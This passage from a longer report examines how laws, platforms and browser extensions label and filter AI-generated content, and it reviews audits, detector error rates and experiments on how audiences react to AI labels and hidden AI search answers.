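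The Code requires visible labels to show the capital letters "AI", in a free EU icon or an equivalent. People must be able to notice the label without clicking anything, and the assistive technology that disabled people use must be able to detect it. A browser extension can probably find any label that a screen reader can, so this requirement also matters for filtering. Facebook's scrambled "Sponsored" label interfered with both screen readers and browser extensions.

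### China, California, India and South Korea

The EU puts unusually little direct responsibility on platforms. Article 50 doesn't require them to look for marks in uploads or to display those marks, and the Code only "encourages" platforms that sign it to preserve metadata. Three of the other four sets of rules require more of platforms. The table describes each set of rules as of the date given, when it was adopted or last amended.

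| Rules | Who must mark or label | Kind of mark | What platforms must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 of the AI Act | Generator companies, and businesses that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written text | Machine-readable on output, visible on deepfakes and that text | No specific duty for other people's uploads |
| China, measures in force since September 2025 | Generator companies, and users who upload AI content | Machine-readable in metadata, visible where content could mislead | Check uploads for marks and show a label |
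| California, AI Transparency Act as amended in 2025 | Companies whose generators have more than 1 million monthly users | Machine-readable in images, video and audio, with a visible label as an option for the user | From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance marks and let users see the information |
| India, information technology rules as amended in February 2026 | Services that offer AI tools, and users who upload to large platforms | Visible labels and embedded metadata | Large platforms must ask uploaders, check their answers and show a label |
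| South Korea, AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Companies that offer generative AI | Visible for realistic content, sometimes machine-readable for the rest | No specific duty for other people's uploads |

China's rules also specify how platforms should label files when the mark is missing. Platforms label a file as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if there is no such metadata but the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if there is neither but the platform finds traces of AI. A filter could use these levels to hide only confirmed AI content.

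California's platform duty covers the largest gap in the European rules, but it has not yet taken effect. It also excludes text, so it would not help readers avoid AI-written articles. South Korea announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so there has been little chance to see what enforcement can do there.

### A duty to label isn't a duty to offer a filter

None of these rules appears to require platforms to let users hide AI content. A platform could obey all of them, label every AI video and still show those videos to everyone. Pinterest has an option to limit AI content, according to *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026), but the company added it voluntarily.

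Lawmakers have required comparable tools before, such as the V-chip and California's coming browser setting for privacy signals. Requiring a filter for AI content would be similar, though platforms might object that it interferes with how they choose what to show.

Providers that sign the European Code must offer a tool that detects their marks, which outsiders could use to build a filter. They must make it available to "third-party integrators" and to people who come across the content. The tool is normally free, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for very heavy use if running it is expensive.

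As an exception, the Code lets providers restrict detectors of watermarks in ordinary text to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because these watermarks are less reliable. A browser extension that tried to hide AI-written articles might therefore not get access.

### How a mark gets from the generator to the viewer

When someone makes a video with a generator that follows the Code, the generator writes into the file's metadata that AI made the video. It also calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the record is genuine and matches the video. According to IPTC, the only existing technology that meets the Code's description is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

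Signing protects the record against forgery but not against removal. If someone changes "AI-generated" to "filmed", the signature no longer matches. If they delete the whole record, the file looks like one that never had a record. The record can also disappear by accident, because a screenshot makes a new file without it and many websites drop metadata when they compress uploads.

The watermark is meant for these cases, since it is part of the picture and can survive a screenshot. But a program can detect a watermark only by checking for the right pattern, and each provider can use its own. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each company's tool in turn. A filter that used ten detectors would need 2,000 checks for someone who scrolls past 200 posts.

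The Code requires providers to fix this by February 2, 2027. They can use a common standard for sending each query to the right detector, or add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use. A shared watermark would also help. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in promoting trust across platforms, in connection with Google's SynthID watermark.

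The information can next be lost at the platform, which may read a mark when the video arrives but not share what it finds. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helps lead C2PA, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. An outside filter then has to test the video itself.

Losses at each stage add up. In an invented example, people upload 100 AI videos, 70 of them made by generators that add marks. Editing and copying destroy the marks on 20, leaving 50 with readable marks. If the platform labels half of those, viewers see 25 labels, and they would see only 50 if it caught every mark.

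### What the audits found

Indicator has run independent tests of labelling on large platforms. In the first, from October 2025, its staff published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

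The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results varied widely by platform:

| Platform | Share of AI items labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved by the second test. The comparison is rough because the second test used a different set of items. If Pinterest received about 100 posts each time, its rise from 55% to 67% could also be partly chance. Labelling also depended on how the auditor had made an item and which device they had uploaded it from. The companies that make the generators are partly to blame. Meta didn't seem to be adding C2PA metadata to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although it sits on C2PA's steering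 committee.

These tests were fairly easy for the platforms because the auditors used well-known generators and didn't try to get past the labels. Platforms probably label a smaller share of all AI uploads than they did in the tests. However, both audits took place before the EU's marking duty applied, and they mostly measure what companies did under their own promises.

Companies' own counts don't show how consistently they label AI content. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024, but Meta doesn't estimate how many AI items went unlabelled. Instagram was the worst performer in Indicator's second audit.

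### AI labels on advertisements

Advertisements are a good test because platforms already have to label them as ads. In February 2025, Meta (2025) described how it labels ads made with its own AI tools. The label appears next to the word "Sponsored" if the ad includes a photorealistic AI-generated person. Otherwise, people may have to open a menu to find it. Meta had not yet explained how it would treat images from other companies' tools. Google also puts its disclosure behind a menu, under "How this ad was made", according to its *AI Transparency in ads*.

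Few people open such menus. For October 2024, Meta reported about 380 billion views of the AI label on ordinary Facebook posts and 26 million actions such as clicking on it, or roughly one action per 15,000 views. A disclosure that appears only after a click will therefore reach almost nobody and wouldn't meet the European Code's requirement for deepfakes.

*Meta Pixel counts more sales from Nov 12* (Rijo, 2026), a trade press article, reports a scan of 37,768 Meta ad files. Of the 3,379 that carried an AI flag, only 2 disclosed the use of AI, a rate of 0.06%, compared with 33% in Indicator's first audit.

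The two figures don't measure the same thing, and the meaning of the lower one depends on how the scan flagged files. If it found provenance marks, Meta had evidence of AI use and didn't show it to users. If it used software that guesses from a picture's appearance, some of the 3,379 may not be AI at all. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-made files would produce up to about 1,900 false alarms in a scan of this size. The law may also not require a visible label on many of the files that are AI, for example if an advertiser used AI to extend a plain background. The scan suggests that disclosure on ads is rare, but it is poor evidence of how many advertisers break the rules.

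### Whether enforcement will help

Large companies are likely to comply more fully. A regulator can test a generator by making an image and looking for the mark, so a company that skips marking would almost certainly be caught if anyone checked. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could then be fined up to €300 million.

Enforcement should also be better organised than it was for "ADV:" labels on email. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, puts the EU's AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms. Together, these powers should cover most of the well-known generators. National authorities handle many of the rest, and Ropes & Gray warns that they may interpret the rules differently.

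The platforms improved between the two audits, before the European duty applied, which suggests that much of the problem is unfinished engineering. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA quickly and only need the will to prioritize it. He seems right about files that arrive with their marks intact.

Content from people who don't want a label is a harder problem. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, warned in comments on a draft of the Code that people who spread disinformation on purpose would face "zero friction". It wanted companies that release base models to build marking into them during training, and sites that host models to make sure the marking stays there. The final Code only encourages model makers to put the watermark in the model itself. If a separate program adds the mark afterwards,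 someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave that program out.

The Code also requires marks to withstand deliberate removal, and signatories can't offer or promote tools for removing them. Companies that haven't signed still can, and the law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* says the Code offers little reassurance about what happens once content spreads across many platforms.

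Filters would make this worse, because the more people filter, the more a publisher gains by leaving off a label. That gain could make it worthwhile to subscribe to an obscure service that adds no marks, or to run an open model. Large generator companies that comply would then lose some customers to those that don't.

In the example of 100 uploads, perfect marking, copying and labelling would raise the number of labels from 25 to 70. The other 30 videos come from generators that don't add marks, and enforcement against known companies doesn't affect them. If 40 of the makers who use marked generators then switch to unmarked ones to avoid filters, the number of labels falls to 30. The number who would switch is unknown and depends mostly on how many viewers use filters. Film studios and well-known advertisers would probably keep using marked generators.

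Labels are therefore likely to become fairly reliable for content from large companies and their ordinary customers, but to remain unreliable for bulk uploads by people who profit from avoiding them. Platforms could catch some of these uploads by looking for unmarked AI content themselves, as email providers did with spam. The Code's drafters judged that software for detecting unmarked AI content wasn't yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, but platforms can also use other evidence, such as an account uploading 200 videos a day.

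## Filters for AI content now in use

Several platforms and search engines let people hide AI content, and independent developers offer browser extensions that do the same. These filters identify AI content by the platform's label, by other users' reports, by its date, or with a detector that analyzes the content itself. The method largely determines what a filter misses and what it hides by mistake.

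### Labels and keywords

The simplest filters hide whatever the platform has labelled as AI-made. Weedout, a $1.99 Safari extension for Mac, removes videos that YouTube labels "Made with AI" from the home feed, search results, related videos and Shorts (short vertical clips). Mandrysz (2026) acknowledges in *Weedout for YouTube* that the extension doesn't try to catch unlabelled slop. Users who don't trust the extension yet can have it dim the videos instead.

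According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the prominent label covers photorealistic videos and those that AI has meaningfully altered. Animated or unrealistic videos carry the disclosure only in the expanded description, so Weedout probably lets AI cartoons through. It would also miss many realistic videos, since YouTube labelled only about half of the AI items in Indicator's second audit.

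Since May 2026, YouTube has added the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator hasn't said whether they used AI. A creator who disagrees can change the disclosure, unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file's C2PA metadata marks it as fully AI-generated. This option protects film-makers whose real footage is mislabeled, but it also lets an AI channel remove a correct label and reappear to Weedout users.

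Other extensions also filter by keyword. Unslop's *Hide AI slop on YouTube and Facebook* describes one that checks each post's visible text, hashtags and platform label. It matches whole words, so "AI" doesn't match "Dubai", and users can whitelist creators they trust. It misses undisclosed AI content that contains none of the keywords.

Keyword filters can't distinguish content made with AI from content about AI, because a filmed lecture called "How AI works" and a clip tagged "AI art" both contain the word "AI". In October 2025, the listing for AI Content Shield, an extension for about 20 sites, described it as blocking "AI-related" videos, posts and articles. Someone using such a filter to find more human journalism would miss articles that people wrote about AI.

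### Blocklists and reports

DuckDuckGo's image filter is the most like an ad blocker. It relies on public lists that volunteers maintain, including the Huge AI Blocklist. It also uses the "nuclear" list written for uBlock Origin, according to Search Engine Journal. Some websites publish almost nothing except AI images, so their addresses are a useful clue that an image is AI-generated, much as an ad server's address is for ads. The address doesn't help when someone copies an AI image to a blog or a social network, and blocking the whole blog would also hide its photographs. DuckDuckGo describes the lists as "not exhaustive".

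User reports can be used to filter individual items on sites that host both AI-generated and human-made content. Slop Block hides YouTube videos that its users have reported to a shared database. Mikeboothdesign, in *Slop Block*, says it was inspired by SponsorBlock, an extension whose users mark the sponsored parts of videos so that others can skip them. Slop Block had 16 users in the summer of 2026, far too few to find most new AI videos. EasyList also depends on a handful of people, but one of its rules can block ads on thousands of pages, while each Slop Block report hides only one video.

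Kagi, a subscription search engine, has its own reviewers check what users report. Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) defines AI slop as deceptive or low-value AI content made to manipulate rankings or attention. In practice, the rules depend mostly on how much of a site is AI-generated. According to its help page *SlopStop*, Kagi ranks a domain lower, typically when more than 80% of the domain's pages are AI-generated. An AI page on a mixed site gets a flag but keeps its rank. Anyone can report a mistake, and Kagi then reviews the item again.

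A 100-page site with 79 AI pages keeps its ranking, but with 81 the whole site drops, including its 19 human-written pages. A content farm with 400 AI pages could stay at the 80% threshold by adding 100 human-written pages, either original or copied. Kagi's reviewers can use their judgement, which a fixed rule in an extension can't.

People can also abuse reports. A Kagi user argues in the forum post *SlopStop is doomed to fail* that somebody will always try to push down competing results. The user thinks the risk is low while Kagi is small and charges for access, but expects it to rise if the service becomes popular.

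### A cut-off date

Slop Evader shows only results from before November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. It uses Google's search service to filter seven sites, including YouTube, Reddit and Stack Exchange, according to ProPakistani's *This Browser Extension Can Help You Avoid “AI Slop” Online*. It needs no label or detector and lets through very little AI content, because such content was rare before that date.

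A date filter also hides all human work published since ChatGPT's release. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, cites a Pew Research Center study that found evidence of AI authorship on more than a third of web pages published after that release. The filter therefore hides nearly two pages without such evidence for every page with it. The artist Tega Brain, who made Slop Evader, intends it mainly to provoke discussion and hopes that search engines will add their own filters.

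### Detectors and their errors

A detector estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. Developers train it on human-made and AI-made examples, and it gives each new item a score. Whoever runs the detector chooses the score above which an item counts as AI. Lowering that threshold flags more AI content but also more human work.

LinkedIn uses detectors to decide which posts to recommend. PetaPixel's *‘Seems Like AI Slop’ Button Added to LinkedIn* (2026) quotes LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, on new classifiers that identify AI slop or "generally low-quality content". Creative Collaboration's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy* (2026) reports that LinkedIn claimed 94% accuracy in early tests but gave no data on false positives.

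Without that data, we can learn little from the 94% figure about how much human work LinkedIn suppresses. Pangram, which sells AI detection, estimated in July 2026 that more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts were entirely AI-written. If 400 of 1,000 posts were by AI, and the detector were right about 94% of AI posts and 94% of human posts, it would flag 376 AI posts and 36 human ones, so about 9% of the flagged posts would be human work. If AI wrote only 100 of the 1,000 posts on another site, the same detector would flag 94 AI posts and 54 human ones, so more than a third would be human work.

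The Pew study found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026, compared with about 2% five years earlier. The earlier pages predate ChatGPT, so many of those flagged were probably false alarms, though some AI writing tools already existed. If the method still wrongly flags up to 2% of human pages, as many as about a fifth of the pages it flagged in 2026 could be human work. False alarms at that rate can't explain the rise, but a filter that hid every flagged page would still hide many that people wrote.

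There is less public evidence on images and video. Neither YouTube's nor TikTok's announcement of its detection methods gives an error rate. 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto moderation* describes an artist, Zakuga, trying to get an "AI modified" label removed. Other Pinterest users complained that AI images still filled their feeds. These are individual complaints, but they show that a platform can label human work as AI and miss AI images at the same time.

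A detector can also be right about AI use and still hide something the viewer wants. The paid version of AI Content Shield is advertised as able to block videos with AI voices. Such a filter would hide mass-produced clips, but also the videos of someone who has lost their voice and narrates their own footage with a synthetic one.

### LinkedIn's "Seems like AI slop" button

On July 30, 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. 404 Media confirmed this in its own tests, described in *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button*. The option doesn't cover comments, according to tbreak. LinkedIn decides what to do with the feedback. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* (2026) reports that users whose posts attract enough of it may see a private message about it. Srinivasan said that no single piece of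 feedback determines how widely a post spreads, and that safeguards stop people from using the button to target others.

Two weeks after the launch, Srinivasan announced that views of content LinkedIn classifies as AI slop had fallen by 40%. The TechRadar writer who reported this found his feed still full of slop. The figure leaves out slop that LinkedIn's classifiers don't recognise, so both can be true. If the classifiers recognise 60 of every 100 slop views and LinkedIn cuts those by 40%, 76 remain. TechSpot points out that LinkedIn hasn't said whether the total amount of AI content is falling.

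### What platforms let people choose

Music services and social networks are introducing filters for AI content. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a test of a setting that lets people adjust how much AI content appears in their main feed. Pinterest's setting covers selected categories and works only when Pinterest can tell that an image is AI-generated, according to Social Media Today. PPC Land's *Pinterest introduces new controls for AI generated content in feeds* reports that the first categories were beauty, art, fashion and home decor. Deezer, a French music-streaming service, will add a switch for filtering AI music before the end of 2026, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

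| Service | What it does for everyone | What a user can choose | How it identifies AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Labels realistic AI videos | More or fewer AI videos, but not none | Creators' labels, metadata, its own detectors and watermarks |
| Pinterest | Labels AI images | Fewer AI images in some categories | Its own system |
| Deezer | Keeps AI tracks out of recommendations | From late 2026, no fully AI-generated music in searches | Its own detector |
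| DuckDuckGo | Shows AI images as usual | No images from listed sources | Volunteer blocklists |
| Kagi | Moves AI images, AI videos and mostly-AI sites down | No AI images or videos at all | User reports that it reviews |

Deezer and Kagi act against AI content by default. Deezer looks for AI tracks itself, so an uploader gains nothing by leaving off a label. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations by October 2026. In April it was receiving 75,000 AI tracks a day, 44% of all new uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

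Apple Music and Spotify depend on record labels and distributors to declare AI use. Spotify acknowledges that a song without an AI credit may still contain AI. A filter built on such credits would have the same weakness as one built on the "ADV:" label for email.

YouTube labels AI content but does not let users filter it out. It began labelling AI tracks on YouTube Music in October 2026, and *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content* (Bonk, 2026) asked for a way to hide them all. A filter for listeners is in development, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026). For ordinary videos, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) could suggest only partial remedies in November, such as switching off Shorts or installing an extension like ByeAI.

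Platforms also control information that outside filters need. In late 2025 TikTok began testing an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read. The watermark should improve TikTok's own labels, but independent extensions can't check it. TikTok also offers AI video tools, so it has a reason to show fewer AI videos to people who dislike them without letting anyone remove them all.

### Work made partly with AI

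Even with a perfect detector, platforms would have to decide how much AI is too much. Deezer's switch excludes music that is entirely AI-generated. A song that someone wrote and sang over an AI drum track would presumably stay, and so might an AI song with lyrics by a person. YouTube mostly considers whether a video looks real, which has little to do with how much of it a person made. LinkedIn tries to hold back generic AI posts while leaving useful posts alone, even if the author used AI, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*.

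People object to AI content for different reasons, so no single threshold suits everyone. A listener who worries about musicians' jobs may want to avoid a song with AI drums, while someone who only dislikes dull music may want to keep every good song, however it was made. Ad blocking mostly doesn't have this problem, because whether someone paid for the space is a yes-or-no question.

One approach is to show readers an estimate of AI use and let them decide. In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack added a Pangram tool that estimates how much of a post or comment its author created with AI help. But readers have to run the tool on a post to get the estimate, so it doesn't remove AI content from a feed as a filter would.

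### AI features that the platform adds

Unlike AI videos that users upload, AI Overviews, the AI-written answers on Google's results pages, appear in a recognisable box. An extension can hide the box with a style rule, as an ad blocker hides an ad, without having to guess whether the text is AI-generated. By May 2026 AI Content Shield offered to remove AI answers from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and the paid version also removed AI summaries of products and reviews on Amazon and eBay.

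Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* that Google doesn't let people turn off its AI search features. The article also says an AI Overview recommended DuckDuckGo's No AI page to people searching for phrases such as "no AI". That page shows no AI answers or chat prompts and filters AI images.

Schools have even less choice. *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says schools can switch off Google's Gemini assistant, but lose Google Search if they switch off its other AI features. This is close to an ad-block wall and, like YouTube's, works best where people depend on the service.

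Hiding an AI answer box also helps only while ordinary results appear beneath it. In May 2026 Google announced that it was putting AI at the center of search. If an AI answer fills the whole page, hiding it leaves nothing to read, and a person who wants links has to use another search engine.

Over the Memorial Day weekend after Google's announcement, visits to DuckDuckGo's No AI page averaged 22.7% more than a week earlier, according to Thurrott's *DuckDuckGo Usage Surges Since Google I/O 26* (2026). Manila Bulletin's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' search is surging* (2026) reports that visits tripled on May 28 and then ran about 84% above the earlier average. DuckDuckGo attributes the rise to the announcement because growth was much faster in the United States than abroad, but the company benefits from that explanation. Percentages without totals also don't show whether thousands or millions of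 people switched.

### How many people use these filters

AI Content Shield grew from 409 Firefox users in late October 2025 to 2,356 in mid-May 2026. By comparison, the ad blocker uBlock Origin had more than 34 million users on Chrome alone in 2024. Unslop's maker says the free extensions that cover only YouTube have between a few hundred and about 1,000 users each.

These counts miss many people who filter AI content. The figures for AI Content Shield cover only Firefox. Someone who adds an AI blocklist to uBlock Origin counts only as an ad-blocker user. Extensions for desktop browsers don't work inside phone apps. Deezer users already get recommendations without the AI tracks the service detects.

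The gap could still reflect low demand, and the available surveys don't settle whether it does. *Why Users Are Fleeing To AI-Free Search* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 57% of people prefer traditional search for important topics. Unslop cites an EMARKETER figure that 56% of consumers see AI slop on social media often or very often. Neither figure measures whether people would turn on a filter, and the V-chip precedent suggests that many who said they would use one never would.

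People's behavior is better evidence, but it also has limits. Srinivasan wrote that more than a million people had clicked LinkedIn's button in two weeks, while TechSpot describes a million uses, which could have come from fewer people. Even a million people would be less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, though many of those accounts must be inactive. Clicking a button on an annoying post also takes much less effort than finding and installing an extension.

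The age of these tools explains part of the gap, but a new extension can spread fast, as Adblock Plus did in 2006. Adblock Plus benefited from an earlier Adblock that had already shown people what to expect and from filter lists that worked well on most sites, while AI Content Shield had neither advantage.

Poor detection probably matters more. AI Content Shield's average rating fell from 4.7 out of 5 with six reviewers to 3.7 with 38. If the first six ratings still count, the other 32 average about 3.5. The sample is small, and some reviewers may have disliked the subscription or found that the extension broke pages, but the drop is what one would expect from a filter that misses much of what people want to hide.

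Filters for AI search answers don't need a detector, so their adoption can help show whether low demand or poor detection limits the use of AI filters. If people want AI filters and poor detection limits their use, tools that remove AI answers should spread much faster than tools that hide AI videos. DuckDuckGo's growth fits that prediction, but only user totals could confirm it. The developer of AI Content Shield added "AI Overviews" to the extension's name between October and May, perhaps after noticing the same thing.

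## How audiences and producers respond to AI labels and filters

An AI label can reduce a producer's audience even if nobody uses a filter, because some people will see the label and skip the content. Researchers have tested this many times, but they have hardly studied whether producers then make something different.

### Labels, belief and sharing

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, with an "AI-generated" label on some of them. People rated the labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It seemed to occur because people assumed AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision.

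*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) repeated the test with a large random sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most online experiments. The label again lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. The results did not differ significantly between texts that argued for one side and texts that gave both. The label lowered perceived accuracy less when the researchers had first drawn people's attention to the use of AI in writing. Labels may therefore matter less as people get used to AI writing, although one experiment can't show a trend.

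Whether a label discourages sharing seems to depend on what it warns about. According to the literature review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Wittenberg and co-authors compared labels about how a post was made with labels about the harm it might do. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about harm were better at discouraging sharing. A label that only identified the post as AI-made barely changed people's intention to engage with it. Someone paid per view earns the same from a video if people still watch it but believe it less.

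People object to some uses of AI more than others. In another experiment in that review, Li and Lu varied the reason a news organisation gave for using an AI-generated picture. People reacted better when the reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money, but in both cases they trusted the organisation less than if it had used a photograph. Music listeners make similar distinctions. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 54% of 9,000 people in eight countries objected to the idea of a favorite artist leaving a whole track almost entirely to AI, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. If people who see a plain AI label assume the worst, as Altay and Gilardi found, the label will also put them off work they would have accepted.

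AI labels can make unlabelled items more credible. In one experiment reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed*, labelling AI pictures made people more receptive to false claims shown with human-made pictures and more skeptical of true claims shown with labelled AI pictures. People apparently took the label as a sign that the claim was false. This helps anyone who puts a false caption on a real photograph, and probably also helps makers of unlabelled AI pictures, since those look human-made too.

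*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. The unlabelled ones may have seemed more believable because others carried labels. Someone who leaves the label off a deepfake therefore avoids the filters and may also gain credibility.

### Labelled posts on real platforms

Experiments usually ask people what they would do with a single post. On a real platform, people scroll past a small label in seconds, so it may affect them less.

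*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. This is weak evidence that labels don't reduce engagement. The posts came from the top search results for common hashtags, so nearly all of them were already popular, and a video that had lost most of its audience because of a label would probably not have been in the sample. Creators also choose whether to label, and those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that affect how many views they get.

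Two 2026 studies, by Seeger and co-authors and by Carney and co-authors, report that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who cite both studies, warn that this could discourage creators from disclosing AI use. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) also found, across 13 experiments, that participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who didn't.

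The evidence suggests that a label by itself makes audiences trust a producer somewhat less and probably drives a small part of them away. I expect much larger losses when a platform or filter acts on the label.

Without labels, people may not notice AI-generated music. In Deezer's survey, 74% of people who stream music thought they had no fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists. Deezer then checked the libraries of about 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. These are different groups of people, and a single track in a large library is enough to count, but many listeners evidently add AI music without knowing it.

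In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song. Random guessing would have produced fewer failures, so the AI songs must have misled people. Listeners who can't hear the difference will stop playing AI music only if something identifies it. In 2026, 41% of people who stream music said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, down from 45% a year earlier.

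### What happened when researchers hid AI Overviews

The best evidence on hiding AI content comes from a randomised trial of Google's AI Overviews, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The 1,065 participants were Americans who used Chrome as their only browser, and they used a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 people, the extension hid the Overviews and moved the ordinary results up. For 396 it changed nothing, and it sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

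Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, not counting ads, compared with 0.61 times for people whose Overviews were hidden. No such click followed 72% of searches with the Overview shown and 54% with it hidden. When Google produced no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference on the other searches.

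Almost the whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Hiding these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding Overviews lower on the page made no difference. But Google chooses the position, so searches with an Overview at the top may differ in other ways from those with one lower down.

In the trial, people whose Google AI Overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches, and searched just as often, as people who saw them. They also clicked on about as many ads, so there is no evidence from the trial that Overviews reduce Google's ad clicks, though a small change would probably not have been detectable.

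Agarwal and Sen later published slightly higher estimates, in which Overviews reduced clicks by 39.8%. Visitors who clicked through from a page with an Overview stayed no longer than others, which seems to contradict Google's claim that Overviews send websites better visits. Links inside Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

The trial also shows that individual users can do little for publishers by hiding Overviews. Someone who sees Overviews makes about 53 clicks to outside sites per 100 searches, and someone who hides them makes about 62, or 18% more. If 5% of people hid Overviews, publishers as a group would gain just under 1% more clicks from Google.

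The trial's report is a preliminary draft, and the trial covered only desktop computers and recruited fewer people than the 1,500 planned in its registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. But other evidence is consistent with its findings. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from 2025 and found that users clicked a result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study makes no causal claim, because questions that trigger an Overview may need fewer clicks anyway. A trade group's survey of publishers, cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that visits from Google fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year before.

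A publisher can keep a reader's visit, whether or not they click on an article, by showing AI answers on its own site. In autumn 2024, The Washington Post ran a trial with 37,561 readers and showed some of them an AI answer above its own search results, with links to up to five of its articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers spread readers' attention more widely and gave them more reading in common.

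### Why websites stayed in AI Overviews

Britain's competition regulator proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google uses their content in AI Overviews. Google has since let websites opt out. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), one of the few studies of AI content that observes producers' choices, found that websites generally stayed in. It is less clear whether sites that had already blocked Google from using their content for AI reacted differently, because the estimates change sign depending on how much weight the largest sites get.

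The trial suggests a reason for sites to stay in Google's AI Overviews. If a site leaves, Google can still write an Overview from other sites, and that Overview still reduces clicks to the site that left. The site also loses its share of the few clicks from links inside the Overview. A publisher that removes its worst ads on its own faces a similar problem.

Agarwal and Sen argue that fewer clicks will weaken publishers' incentive to produce good information. This is the loss-of-investment claim made about ad blockers, applied to Google's AI Overviews. Their trial can't test this claim because hiding Overviews from 374 people doesn't change any website's budget.

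### AI music uploads since Deezer cut their reach

Platforms can reduce the audience of AI content much faster than users can. Deezer began detecting fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025 and removed them from its recommendations that year. It has published upload counts ever since. The counts come from Music Business Worldwide, WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and Wendel. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

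| Month | Fully AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | | |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | | |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | | |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | |

Uploads of AI tracks grew about ninefold after Deezer started to act against them, while uploads of other tracks hardly changed. AI music therefore seems to have added to human music without replacing it, at least in the number of tracks uploaded. Some of the "other" tracks may also contain AI.

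These figures don't show that cutting reach fails, because nobody knows how fast uploads would have grown otherwise. AI music tools improved and became easier to use over the same period. Musicians also usually upload through distributors, which send each track to many services at once, so an uploader saves almost nothing by skipping Deezer and would stop only if the track no longer paid on the larger services either.

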